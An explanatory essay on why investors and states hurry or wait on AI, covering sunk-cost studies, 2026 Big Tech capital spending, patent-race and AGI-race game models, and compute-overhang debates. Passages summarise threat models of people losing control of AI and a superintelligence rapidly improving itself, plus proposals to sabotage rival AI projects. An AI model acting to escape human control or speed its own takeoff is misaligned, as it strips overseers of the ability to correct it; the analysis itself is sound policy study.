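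People may also persist because quitting would mean admitting that they were wrong. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one has already put in so much. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive funding research at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division would get $10 million, while others inherited someone else's choice. He then told them whether that division had done well or badly and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The averages in the other groups were between $8 million and $10 million.

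Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested a situation closer to a technology investor's in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked people whether an airline company should spend the last $1 million of a $10 million project to build a plane that radar couldn't detect, after a rival had started selling a better one. About 85 per cent said yes. When the question mentioned no earlier spending, only 17 per cent wanted to put $1 million into such a plane.

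The money already spent may not be the whole explanation, because the first version also described the plane as 90 per cent finished. When Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied spending and completion separately in 1993, they found that people cared a good deal about how close the project was to completion and little about how much had been spent. This can be reasonable, since an almost finished project needs less money to finish.

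Experience also seems to help. In 1990 Garland and two colleagues gave petroleum geologists an imaginary drilling programme with a growing number of dry wells. The more dry wells they read about, the less willing they were to pay for the next. Geologists expect most wells to be dry and know what a run of them means, whereas Staw's students had only vague results to interpret. Staw and two colleagues also followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that the banks wrote off bad loans more readily after their senior managers changed. New managers had fewer old decisions to defend, although boards may also have hired them to deal with the bad loans.

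These studies do more to explain why people continue than why they hurry. None of them asked anyone to choose a pace, and an investor can escalate by paying the same amount for ten more years. People hurry only when they have a deadline, and funders often set one. The abstract of *A Sociology of Expectations* describes promises as crucial when a technology has not yet proved useful but investment must continue. A manager in that position who admits that the work needs five years without results to show may lose the funding.

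Debt makes the incentive worse. Suppose a company has assets worth 60 and owes its lenders 100. If it stops, the lenders take everything and the owners get nothing. A hurried project that uses all the assets has a 20 per cent chance of producing 200 and otherwise produces nothing. Its expected value is 40, so it loses 20 on average. But the owners prefer it because it gives them a 20 per cent chance of keeping 100 after paying the debt.

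Some deadlines are real rather than a product of bad incentives. The Atlantic company's directors probably faced a real one in June 1858, because their cable would deteriorate in storage and their ships were borrowed. Outsiders find it hard to tell a manager with a real deadline from one who is afraid of losing funding, because both will say that the project must go ahead now or never.

### When people wait or give up

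Waiting has value if the next year will bring information. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build, and in a year everyone will know whether it is worth 180 or 60, with even odds. An investor who builds today can expect 120 in a year, worth 109 now at a 10 per cent discount rate, for a profit of 9. An investor who waits will build only if the plant is worth 180, which gives an even chance of making 80, worth about 36 today. Waiting is better by 27, unless the head start would earn more than that.

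Economists call this the option value of waiting. It is largest when investors can't recover what they spend and will learn the answer whether or not they spend. American broadcasters could wait for digital television because others were working on it. If nobody learns anything until someone builds the plant, waiting only postpones the answer. Small experiments can sometimes provide the answer more cheaply, as the British committee's cable tests did between 1859 and 1861.

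Some funders have given up on AI in the past, during periods that researchers call AI winters. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding disappeared. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had yet had the impact its researchers had promised, and British support shrank to a few universities. A second winter began in the late 1980s, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and the American military research agency, DARPA, cut its programmes.

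Researchers could lose their funding even after meeting their targets if funders did not believe that this brought a useful product closer. From 1971 to 1976, DARPA paid for work on computers that could understand speech. A system called Harpy met the goal of handling about a thousand words, but it accepted only sentences that followed a narrow set of rules. DARPA declined to pay for a second programme.

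The researchers were enthusiastic, but a few public agencies controlled the money. The agencies could stop funding the work with little loss because they owned no large half-built asset and had other uses for the funds. Machine translation and speech recognition eventually worked very well, so any doubters who thought them impossible were wrong. Stopping the funding was not necessarily a mistake, though, because at a discount rate of 10 per cent, a payoff forty years away is worth about 2 per cent of its size today.

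Hurrying therefore makes most sense when there is strong evidence that the leap is possible and near, and when extra money would shorten the wait. Waiting is better when others will soon settle the main uncertainty, or when a cheap test could. Quitting makes sense when a project keeps missing milestones that a workable one should have passed. In practice, the choice also depends on who holds the money. Owners of a half-finished asset tend to press on, while a funder with an annual budget can easily stop funding the project.

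### The spending on AI

AI companies now face this choice with far larger sums. The Financial Times put the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at about $410 billion in 2025. In late October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) estimated their combined plans for that year at $720 billion to $740 billion, at least $80 billion more than they had planned in January. Much of this pays for chips and data centres, though Amazon's total also includes warehouses.

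The table compares Fitzgerald's figures for the plans with July to September results from Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) and Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after its running costs and investment. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Spent, July–September | Free cash flow, July–September |
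|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 75.8 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 | −9.1 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 35 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 | 45.2 | 18.6 |

In the same quarter a year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over. Now they are about $45 billion short and are raising money from outside. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares and Meta $95 billion, with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell the kind of equipment the money will buy. The four companies and the software firm Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

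The project has produced some results. Google's cloud business, which rents out computing, took in $30.7 billion in the quarter, slightly more than double its revenue a year earlier. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent to $46 billion, and Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 per cent. Google says that customers want more capacity than it can supply. But the $77 billion that Google and Amazon took in from cloud services is revenue before costs, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. Their parent companies invested $127 billion in the same three months. AI may also be hurting Google's search business, where revenue growth slowed from 19 per cent at the start of the year to 12 per cent as users read AI summaries instead of clicking on links.

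Returns like these explain much of the spending, because a company with customers waiting has an ordinary reason to build. The technology has also produced results, passing many visible milestones. But investors lack evidence that the revenue will eventually cover the cost.

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, told analysts that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw a bigger risk in moving too slowly. A month later he added that if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, took longer than hoped, Meta could use the extra computers for its existing business and build more slowly until it needed them all.

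That is a good argument for land, buildings and power connections, which will still be useful in ten years. It is much weaker for chips, which lose most of their value within a few years. A company that bought its chips for a leap in 2027 would have to replace many of them if the leap came in 2032. Short-lived equipment also raises the running cost in the delay calculation, which gives its owners a stronger reason to want the leap early.

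Shareholders read the same accounts differently, and the four companies lost about $900 billion of market value on the Thursday after their results. Alphabet fell by 13 per cent, while Microsoft, the only one with cash left over, held steady. Microsoft's plan was also the only one to shrink between July and October, by $5 billion, but Fitzgerald attributes that to outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

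None of this proves that the executives are escalating a failing commitment. They raised their planned spending while sales were growing quickly, and managers with no past decisions to defend might have done the same. Stronger evidence would be a company that kept raising its spending after demand had weakened, or a new chief executive who cut a programme that their predecessor had defended.

The need to keep funders is easier to see and is likely to grow. SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to increase its investment from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for data centres. Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies could together spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their own cash would cover. These companies could slow down without asking anyone when they paid from profits, but they will now have to persuade lenders and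 new shareholders that the payoff is close enough to be worth the wait.

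## Why does expecting a breakthrough make rivals hurry?

A company with a rival can lose far more than one year's payoff by finishing late. In the earlier example, finishing in year 9 instead of year 10 had a present value of 4.6. If a competitor would otherwise have taken the whole market before year 10, that value rises to about 42. The pressure to hurry therefore depends on how much worse it is to come second, and people who expect a sudden leap often assume it is much worse.

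### Patent races

Patents are the simplest case, because the law rewards the first inventor and gives the others nothing. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) modeled several identical firms competing to make the same invention. Each firm pays for its research at the start. Spending more raises its hazard rate, which is its chance of succeeding at any moment if it hasn't already, but beyond some point each extra dollar adds less.

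Suppose two firms want a prize worth 100, and the discount rate is 10 per cent. A firm that spends 4 gets a hazard rate of 10 per cent a year, and must spend four times as much to double that rate. The table compares how the firms act as rivals with how they would act if they shared the prize and planned together.

| | As rivals | Planning together |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by each firm | 11.9 | 5.3 |
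| Expected wait for the invention | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| Joint value after costs | 53.8 | 59.1 |

When the two firms compete, they get the invention about a year and a half sooner than if they worked together, but they spend more than twice as much and their combined profit is lower. Each firm gains when its own chance of winning rises, even if its rival's chance falls by the same amount and the two gain nothing overall. Loury also found that too many firms join the race, for much the same reason.

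In his model, each firm spends less as more rivals enter, because its chance of winning falls. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, got the opposite result by having firms pay a running cost until one succeeds, instead of paying up front. A firm that succeeds now gains the prize but gives up what it could expect from staying in the race. New rivals reduce the value of staying in, so winning now gains the firm more, and each firm spends more. AI companies buy chips and buildings in advance but pay for electricity and staff as they go, so neither model fits them exactly.

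Both models include only the firms' gains. Suppose the invention in the example is worth 300 to society, but the winner can collect only 100. Society would then do best if each firm spent about 12.8, slightly more than the rivals spend anyway. So a race isn't always wasteful, and it may even be too slow when inventors keep only a small share of the benefit. If haste endangers other people, the race is more likely to be too fast.

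Rivals don't always race. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, if two firms would both lose money by staying in the race until the discovery, even a tiny head start makes the follower give up. This result assumes that firms can't vary their effort and that experience improves their chances. Under these conditions, a firm has a reason to start early and to make sure everyone knows it is ahead.

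### Two countries and one AGI

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) applied similar reasoning to countries in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They work at RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. They define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI, with materially different payoffs.

In the model, two countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a cautious pace and a hasty one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it. If only one hurries, the cautious country has a chance x, which is less than half. If either country hurries, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as war, misuse or losing control of the AI.

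Suppose the rival is cautious. A country that is also cautious can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it hurries, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Hurrying is therefore better when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the first-mover advantage, A − B, multiplied by how much hurrying improves the chance of getting it. If the rival is already hurrying, both countries will bear c whatever this country does, so it should always hurry too.

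The table gives one country's expected payoff when x is 0.3 and c is 10.

| Its own pace | Rival's pace | A = 100, B = 20 | A = 70, B = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 60 | 60 |
| Hasty | Cautious | 66 | 54 |
| Cautious | Hasty | 34 | 46 |
| Hasty | Hasty | 50 | 50 |

When A is 100 and B is 20, the left side of the formula is 16. Each country does better by hurrying, whatever the other does, so both hurry and each gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had been cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promising to be cautious doesn't help because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

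When A is 70 and B is 50, the left side is only 4. A country that expects its rival to be cautious has no reason to hurry, so mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual haste. With these numbers, a country should hurry only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to hurry. An agreement that both sides can check could keep both estimates below that level.

A and B add up to 120 in both cases, so AGI has the same total value and only the division changes. In this model, someone who expects an enormous leap whose benefits soon spread to everyone has little reason to race. A technology can arrive suddenly and still be easy to copy, so discontinuity alone doesn't determine whether rivals have a reason to race.

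### When waiting earns nothing

Countries can change course as they go, so Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries receive interim returns. If both are cautious, each earns C. A country that hurries alone earns F. If each country chooses one pace and keeps to it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is stable when

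C − F > ((1 − p) / p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c].

With A at 100 and B at 20, the expression in square brackets equals 6. The table shows how much greater the reward for caution must be in each round than the reward for hurrying alone.

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra interim return needed | 0.06 | 0.67 | 6 | 54 |

If AGI is unlikely in any one round, a small steady benefit from caution is enough to restrain the countries, because they will receive it many times. But almost no ordinary benefit will restrain them if AGI could well arrive in the next round. If AI yields no returns before AGI arrives, caution fails however remote AGI is, because only the final prize matters. Disappointing returns from today's AI could therefore remove a reason for restraint.

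Good interim returns discourage racing only if a cautious country earns more in the meantime (C) than one that hurries (F). Abraham and colleagues leave open which is larger. F could easily be larger, since a country that hurries may also sell better products sooner, and good interim returns would then encourage racing.

Caution is easier to keep up if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both start out cautious, but once either one hurries, both hurry from then on. In the earlier, harder case, with A at 100, B at 20 and no interim returns, staying cautious is worth 60. Hurrying first is worth 50 plus 16 times the chance that AGI arrives during the one round in which only that country is hurrying. It is the better choice only if that chance is above 62.5 per cent.

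A round here is the time a country needs to notice that its rival is hurrying and to respond. A country that expects AGI within ten years has good reason to stay cautious if it could detect cheating within months, but not if it thinks its rival could go from ordinary AI to AGI before anyone noticed. Expecting a leap is therefore most damaging when people also expect it to come without warning.

Abraham and colleagues invented all these payoffs rather than estimating them, so their work doesn't show which case the United States and China are in. They also assume that both governments hold the same beliefs about the risks and benefits, and that the shared danger is no worse when two countries hurry than when one does. In the repeated game, hurrying affects only who gets AGI and how dangerous it is. It never makes AGI arrive sooner, so the model leaves out the most common argument for acceleration,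 that people would enjoy the benefits earlier.

Experts also disagree about whether haste raises the danger. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. Companies that had sometimes held back finished models for many months were giving outside testers a few days or weeks. He accepts that better safety procedures explain some of the change, but points out that companies kept releasing models with problems they could easily have found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also had written policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

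The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that a long, murky approach to AGI is more dangerous than a quick one, because governments that can't tell how far their rivals have got are more likely to misjudge them. She wants the race to be transparent as well as fast, so that rivals can see each other's test results and computing power. But she concedes that a country may be at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival doesn't. Governments would still have to create the conditions she describes, whereas Brundage has evidence of what competition has done so far.

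### From a lead to dominance

Some people think the country that comes second would get almost nothing. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Whether a small head start becomes decisive depends heavily on takeoff speed. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. If AI becomes twice as capable every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's, but if AI becomes a hundred times as capable every year, the leader's is ten times as capable.

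*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts published expert statements about advanced AI into three groups, one of which it calls the dominance doctrine. Supporters of this doctrine expect AI to take over AI research, speeding up progress and widening a small lead until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader then to use its AI to design weapons and defences that can cheaply disable its opponents, including their nuclear forces, and finally to stop all other AI projects by threats or attack.

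Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" make much the same forecast of rapid progress, but they expect people to lose control of the AI, while supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the winner to stay in charge. Supporters of the third, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to do many human jobs without letting any state defeat the rest. Amadori and colleagues don't count how many experts hold each doctrine, and they say many hedge between them. They work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and at the AI company Conjecture.

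Even if AI research does speed up in this way, the follower may still be able to catch up. If two projects are six months apart on the same accelerating path, the follower can reach any given level six months after the leader. It falls behind for good only if the leader stops it, or if it lacks something it needs, such as chips. The leader also has to be willing to stop it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own.

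American policy documents mostly rely on a milder idea, that of an ordinary first-mover advantage. *Winning the Race*, the White House's AI plan of July 2025, describes a race for global dominance in AI in which the country with the largest AI industry would set world standards and gain economic and military benefits. As Kreps notes, the plan also supports models that anyone can download. A government that thought a single model could decide who ruled the world would probably not support that.

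In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 stops short of that, but it describes military AI as a race that speed will win, and it treats the risks of moving too slowly as greater than those of imperfect alignment. In the RAND model, this amounts to claiming that (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. That may be right, but supporting it requires estimates of both quantities.

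### Why a decisive prize makes racing dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the dominance doctrine's premises for the sake of argument and reach the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. The case for racing then depends on a sudden leap, because if progress were gradual, other states would see the danger coming and either catch up or intervene.

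But a government that expects a rival to gain such power has a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could avoid that danger if China did not understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to work in secret, but a project that needs vast amounts of electricity, equipment and staff would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win. In that case the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the work, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

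The premise also makes losing control of the AI more dangerous. An AI that could overpower China's armed forces could presumably overpower America's. The sudden progress needed to produce it would leave little time to check whether the methods for controlling weaker systems still worked. Even if the controls held, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which could destroy the democracy their government had raced to protect.

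Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer that neither raced, and that each would race only out of fear that the other was racing. They call this a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the RAND case with the smaller first-mover advantage. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine.

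One of the paper's own examples shows how the argument can fail. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards that as just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead unless an agreement could bring the 20 per cent below 10. This result depends on the 10, which, like the 20, is invented.

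Much therefore depends on whether each side could check what the other was doing. Katzke and Futerman think it could, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need access to secrets that no government wants to share. Vaynman and Volpe's view looks more realistic for now, since the companies that train the most advanced models also sell them to ordinary customers.

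*The Manhattan Trap* is a strong reply to people who want to race because they expect the winner to dominate the world, but a much weaker one to people who only want American companies to stay a year ahead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage may discourage racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that any state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

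A rival could begin by spying on the project and then secretly damage its data or software. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Protecting the project would be hard, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies could still get in. A government that understood this would see little point in trying for a monopoly, because it would probably lose the project before finishing it.

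Hendrycks and colleagues reject the plan for an American Manhattan Project for this reason. They also reject a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could verify that everyone had stopped. Their proposal discourages a bid for total dominance but leaves most ordinary competition in place. They still want the United States to compete by making its own chips and using AI widely in its economy and armed forces.

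The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than it looks, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and everyone knows roughly what would follow. AI progress has no comparable moment, so governments would have to decide which training run to treat as unacceptable. They may notice a sudden advance too late, or find that no single step seems worth a war if progress is gradual. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on warning steps and allow some inspection, but that requires much of the trust that rivals lack, which is why they needed deterrence.

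Secret sabotage works best when the victim takes it for an ordinary fault, but a threat deters only people who know about it. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that threats of retaliation are much weaker when the victim can't tell who attacked. That makes sabotage less risky for the attacker, but it also makes governments more likely to blame a rival for an accident or retaliate against the wrong country.

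James Fearon, another contributor, doubts that AGI could overturn nuclear deterrence. A country trying to disarm a nuclear power would have to find and destroy almost all of that power's weapons at once, using a plan it could never fully test. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off any network. If Fearon is right, the winner of the race could become much richer and stronger but still be unable to invade a nuclear-armed rival safely, so the gap between A and B would be smaller than the dominance doctrine implies.

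But Fearon's argument helps only if governments believe it. Mueller points out that a leader who wrongly expects a rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike may still attack first. Public claims that AI will bring total dominance could therefore provoke an attack even if they are false.

### When second place is good enough

A country that comes second can sometimes do better than the one that comes first, because it can copy what worked and avoid expensive mistakes. Abraham and colleagues say this possibility would change their results. Suppose the payoffs in their model are 50 for the first country and 70 for the second, with x and c as before. Caution is then better whatever the rival does. If the rival is cautious, a country gets 60 by being cautious too and 46 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, it gets 54 by being cautious and 50 by hurrying.

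Going second can be an advantage. In high-definition television, for example, the Americans gained by choosing their standard later than Japan. But if everyone would rather be second, nobody wants to pay for the first attempt. Patents exist partly to solve that problem.

Being first matters little with many technologies. No country gained a lasting advantage by opening the first electric power station, and the large gains went to factory owners who rebuilt around electric motors decades later. Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe into how electricity and other general-purpose technologies affect military power. If AI spreads through the economy in the same way, a state can remain competitive without the most advanced systems, as long as its firms, schools and armed forces can use good ones. Abraham and colleagues cite signs that China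 and the United States may be pursuing different goals, with China concentrating on wide use and the United States on the most advanced models.

Being first could bring a lasting advantage in some parts of AI. A company that reaches customers first may be hard to displace, and a country whose AI greatly speeds up its own research might stay ahead for a long time. The value of hurrying depends on how quickly and cheaply a follower can catch up. Haste gains little if catching up takes only months, but a lead may justify some risk if the leader can keep others out.

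Governments have to act on their estimate of the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second, and overestimating it can be enough to start a race. Suppose the true payoffs are 70 and 50, but both countries think they are 100 and 20. Both will hurry, and each will get 50 on average instead of the 60 it could have had. Because both hurry, each still has a one-half chance of being first.

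## Does expecting a leap always favour speed?

People who expect a leap in AI disagree about how fast to go, and so do people who expect gradual change. Supporters of the dominance doctrine want to hurry because they think the first country to build superintelligence could overpower all the others. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also expects very rapid progress because AI is starting to do the research that produces better AI. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks AI companies to slow down.

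The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants speed for its ordinary benefits. In an essay for his firm, a16z, he lists new medicines, scientific breakthroughs and a golden age for the arts. OpenAI gives a different reason in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It expects steady progress and thinks that releasing each model helps it make the next one safe. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst results. His objection would apply even if progress were slow, though he doesn't forecast that.

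| | Go faster | Go slower |
|---|---|---|
| **Expecting sudden change** | Dominance doctrine: the winner could overpower everyone else | Amodei: self-improving AI could outrun efforts to control it |
| **Change may be gradual** | Andreessen: delay postpones the benefits. OpenAI in 2025: each release teaches lessons for the next | Karpf: an unregulated race rewards harmful uses of AI |

Amodei's place in the table depends on what "sudden" means. In January 2026 he described a "smooth, unyielding increase" in AI's abilities, in a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*. He also thought AI might be able to build its own successor within one or two years. So he expects the growth rate to change without a discontinuity.

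The table also treats suddenness as something people can predict but not change. In 2023 OpenAI made an argument for speed that doesn't fit the table, because it assumed companies could make a leap less likely by moving sooner.

### Hurrying to prevent a leap

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people, institutions and laws would have time to adapt. Many people at OpenAI thought that the safest combination was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

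A late AGI with a slow takeoff sounds safer still, since it would give people more time beforehand and just as much afterwards. Altman's argument works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, and he gave two reasons to think it does. The first was that companies could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. In 2023 only a handful of companies, nearly all of them Western, could train the most advanced models, and more would probably join them later. But a company that hurries can attract rivals, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

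His other reason was that an early AGI would leave less of an overhang. An overhang is a stock of unused inputs, usually computing hardware, that developers could put to use all at once. Suppose governments banned larger training runs for three years while chipmakers kept improving their chips. When the ban ended, a company could train a much bigger model for the same money, and AI might suddenly become much more capable. If companies had used the better chips as they arrived, they would have made the same progress in smaller steps.

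The size of the jump depends on what keeps improving during the ban. Researchers often measure the inputs to AI as "effective compute", the computing used to train a model multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that computing for the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, and that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year. If computing grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, or about 2,460-fold in three years. Much of this growth comes from companies spending more. The computing that a fixed budget buys grows far more slowly, and the table uses an assumed rate of 1.4-fold a year.

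| What continues during a three-year pause | Jump in effective compute at the end | Time the old trend would need for the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 2.7-fold | 5 months |
| Cheaper hardware and better algorithms | 74-fold | 20 months |
| Cheaper hardware, better algorithms and growing budgets | 2,460-fold | 36 months |

If only hardware improves, developers make a jump equal to five months of ordinary progress but remain about 900-fold behind where they would have been without the pause. They catch up completely only if everything else keeps growing as fast as before.

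A pause therefore gives safety researchers 36 more months with today's models but less time with better ones. If only hardware improves, they lose five months with the better models, and the pause is a net loss only if each of those months is worth nearly eight times as much as a month with today's. If algorithms improve too, they lose twenty months, and each needs to be worth only about 1.8 times as much. Altman's case is much stronger if work on algorithms continues and researchers learn far more from advanced models than from current ones.

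### Would an overhang build up?

A pause would probably slow the inputs as well. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a 2023 essay on an online forum, points out that AI companies' demand for chips pays for much of the research and many of the factories that produce better chips. During a pause, fewer people would enter the field and companies would build fewer of the tools needed for large training runs. Companies would also need time to use any overhang. If they took two years to build data centres and train larger models, progress after the pause might be no faster than in an ordinary two-year takeoff.

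Readers of the essay replied that governments would probably cap only the largest training runs. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models for their customers, and researchers would keep improving algorithms on smaller models. One reader calculated that developers could train a model with about 32,000 times as much effective compute after a three-year pause. That is thirteen times the growth that Epoch's rates imply for three years without a pause, so some of the assumptions must be far too generous. One assumption is that chipmakers would produce three generations of chips in three years, each four times as good as the last, for a 64-fold improvement. The fourfold figure comes from two graphics cards released about two years apart, and at that pace hardware would improve only eightfold in three years.

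A cap on training would probably leave much of the demand for chips in place, as the readers argued. But companies also buy chips for the larger models they hope to train, and if a pause made them cut those orders, chipmakers would have less reason to build factories. The overhang argument is also weak against a limit on chip production itself, which one reader preferred, because a factory that opens five years late can't easily make up the lost output.

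AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search of several hundred graphs of technological progress for past cases of overhang. The closest match was the land speed record. Record-breaking stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and the record rose little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to its old trend and soon levelled off. Few people spent much money on land speed records, so nobody had a strong reason to build a jet car sooner.

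The graph for optical cables fits the predicted pattern better, with a pause and then rapid growth back to the old trend. But no outside event had interrupted the work. Engineers had to make three improvements at once before the next generation of cable would work, and the gains all arrived at the same time.

AI Impacts suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists replaced the halt with strict guidelines the next year, and some restrictions remain. A ban can also drive investors and skilled workers into other fields, and they may not come back when it ends.

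The search is good evidence that technologies don't usually catch up quickly after an interruption, but weaker evidence about a cap on AI training that ended on a fixed date, because hardly any technology has had a pause like that. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, but thinks AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one.

Other critics doubt that hurrying would prevent a leap even if overhangs do build up. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, which they expect to kill everyone. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that intelligence has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was gradual but still far too quick for other animals to adapt. Similarly, an AI that needed a large share of the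 world's computers might find better algorithms and chip designs, and thousands of faster AIs could soon follow.

Training can also create an overhang. A company may need far more chips to train a model than to run one copy of it, so when training ends, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Using every chip as soon as it arrives doesn't remove this problem.

The same page accuses Altman of abandoning his own reasoning when he later rushed to build far more computing hardware. He had wanted AGI to arrive while computing was still scarce, and building more hardware makes that less likely, even if OpenAI avoids an overhang by using new data centres as soon as they open.

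A better defence of hurrying is that fast progress now could mean slower progress later, when AI is more dangerous. Companies can't multiply their spending on computing every year for long, and some of the largest already invest more cash than their businesses bring in. As they approach the limits of money, electricity and chip production, they have less room for a sudden increase later. But this defence works only if companies reach those limits before AI can speed up its own development. If self-improvement comes first, hurrying brings the takeoff closer and makes more hardware available for it.

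### OpenAI stops expecting a breakthrough

In March 2025 OpenAI said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one "discontinuous moment" and instead saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Altman had said something similar in 2023, but he had also warned that AI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes surprisingly quickly. OpenAI had hoped in 2023 to bring about a gradual transition, and by 2025 it considered one likely.

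With the new forecast, OpenAI had a simpler argument for releasing its models. If AGI comes in one jump, a company can't learn much about it from today's models. It can only practise, by treating them with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gives the example of GPT-2, a language model it at first held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, each model resembles the next, so the company can learn from the problems that users find. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concludes that releasing models makes AI safer.

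This argument doesn't depend on an overhang, and it supports small steps more than fast ones. A company could release models often and still slow its research, so that each model differed only a little from the last.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disputed the company's account of GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he said OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually, so it was already practising iterative deployment. The report adds that frequent releases also suit OpenAI's business. If Brundage is right, OpenAI used iterative deployment while it still expected a sudden breakthrough, so the method doesn't depend on the company's new forecast of gradual progress.

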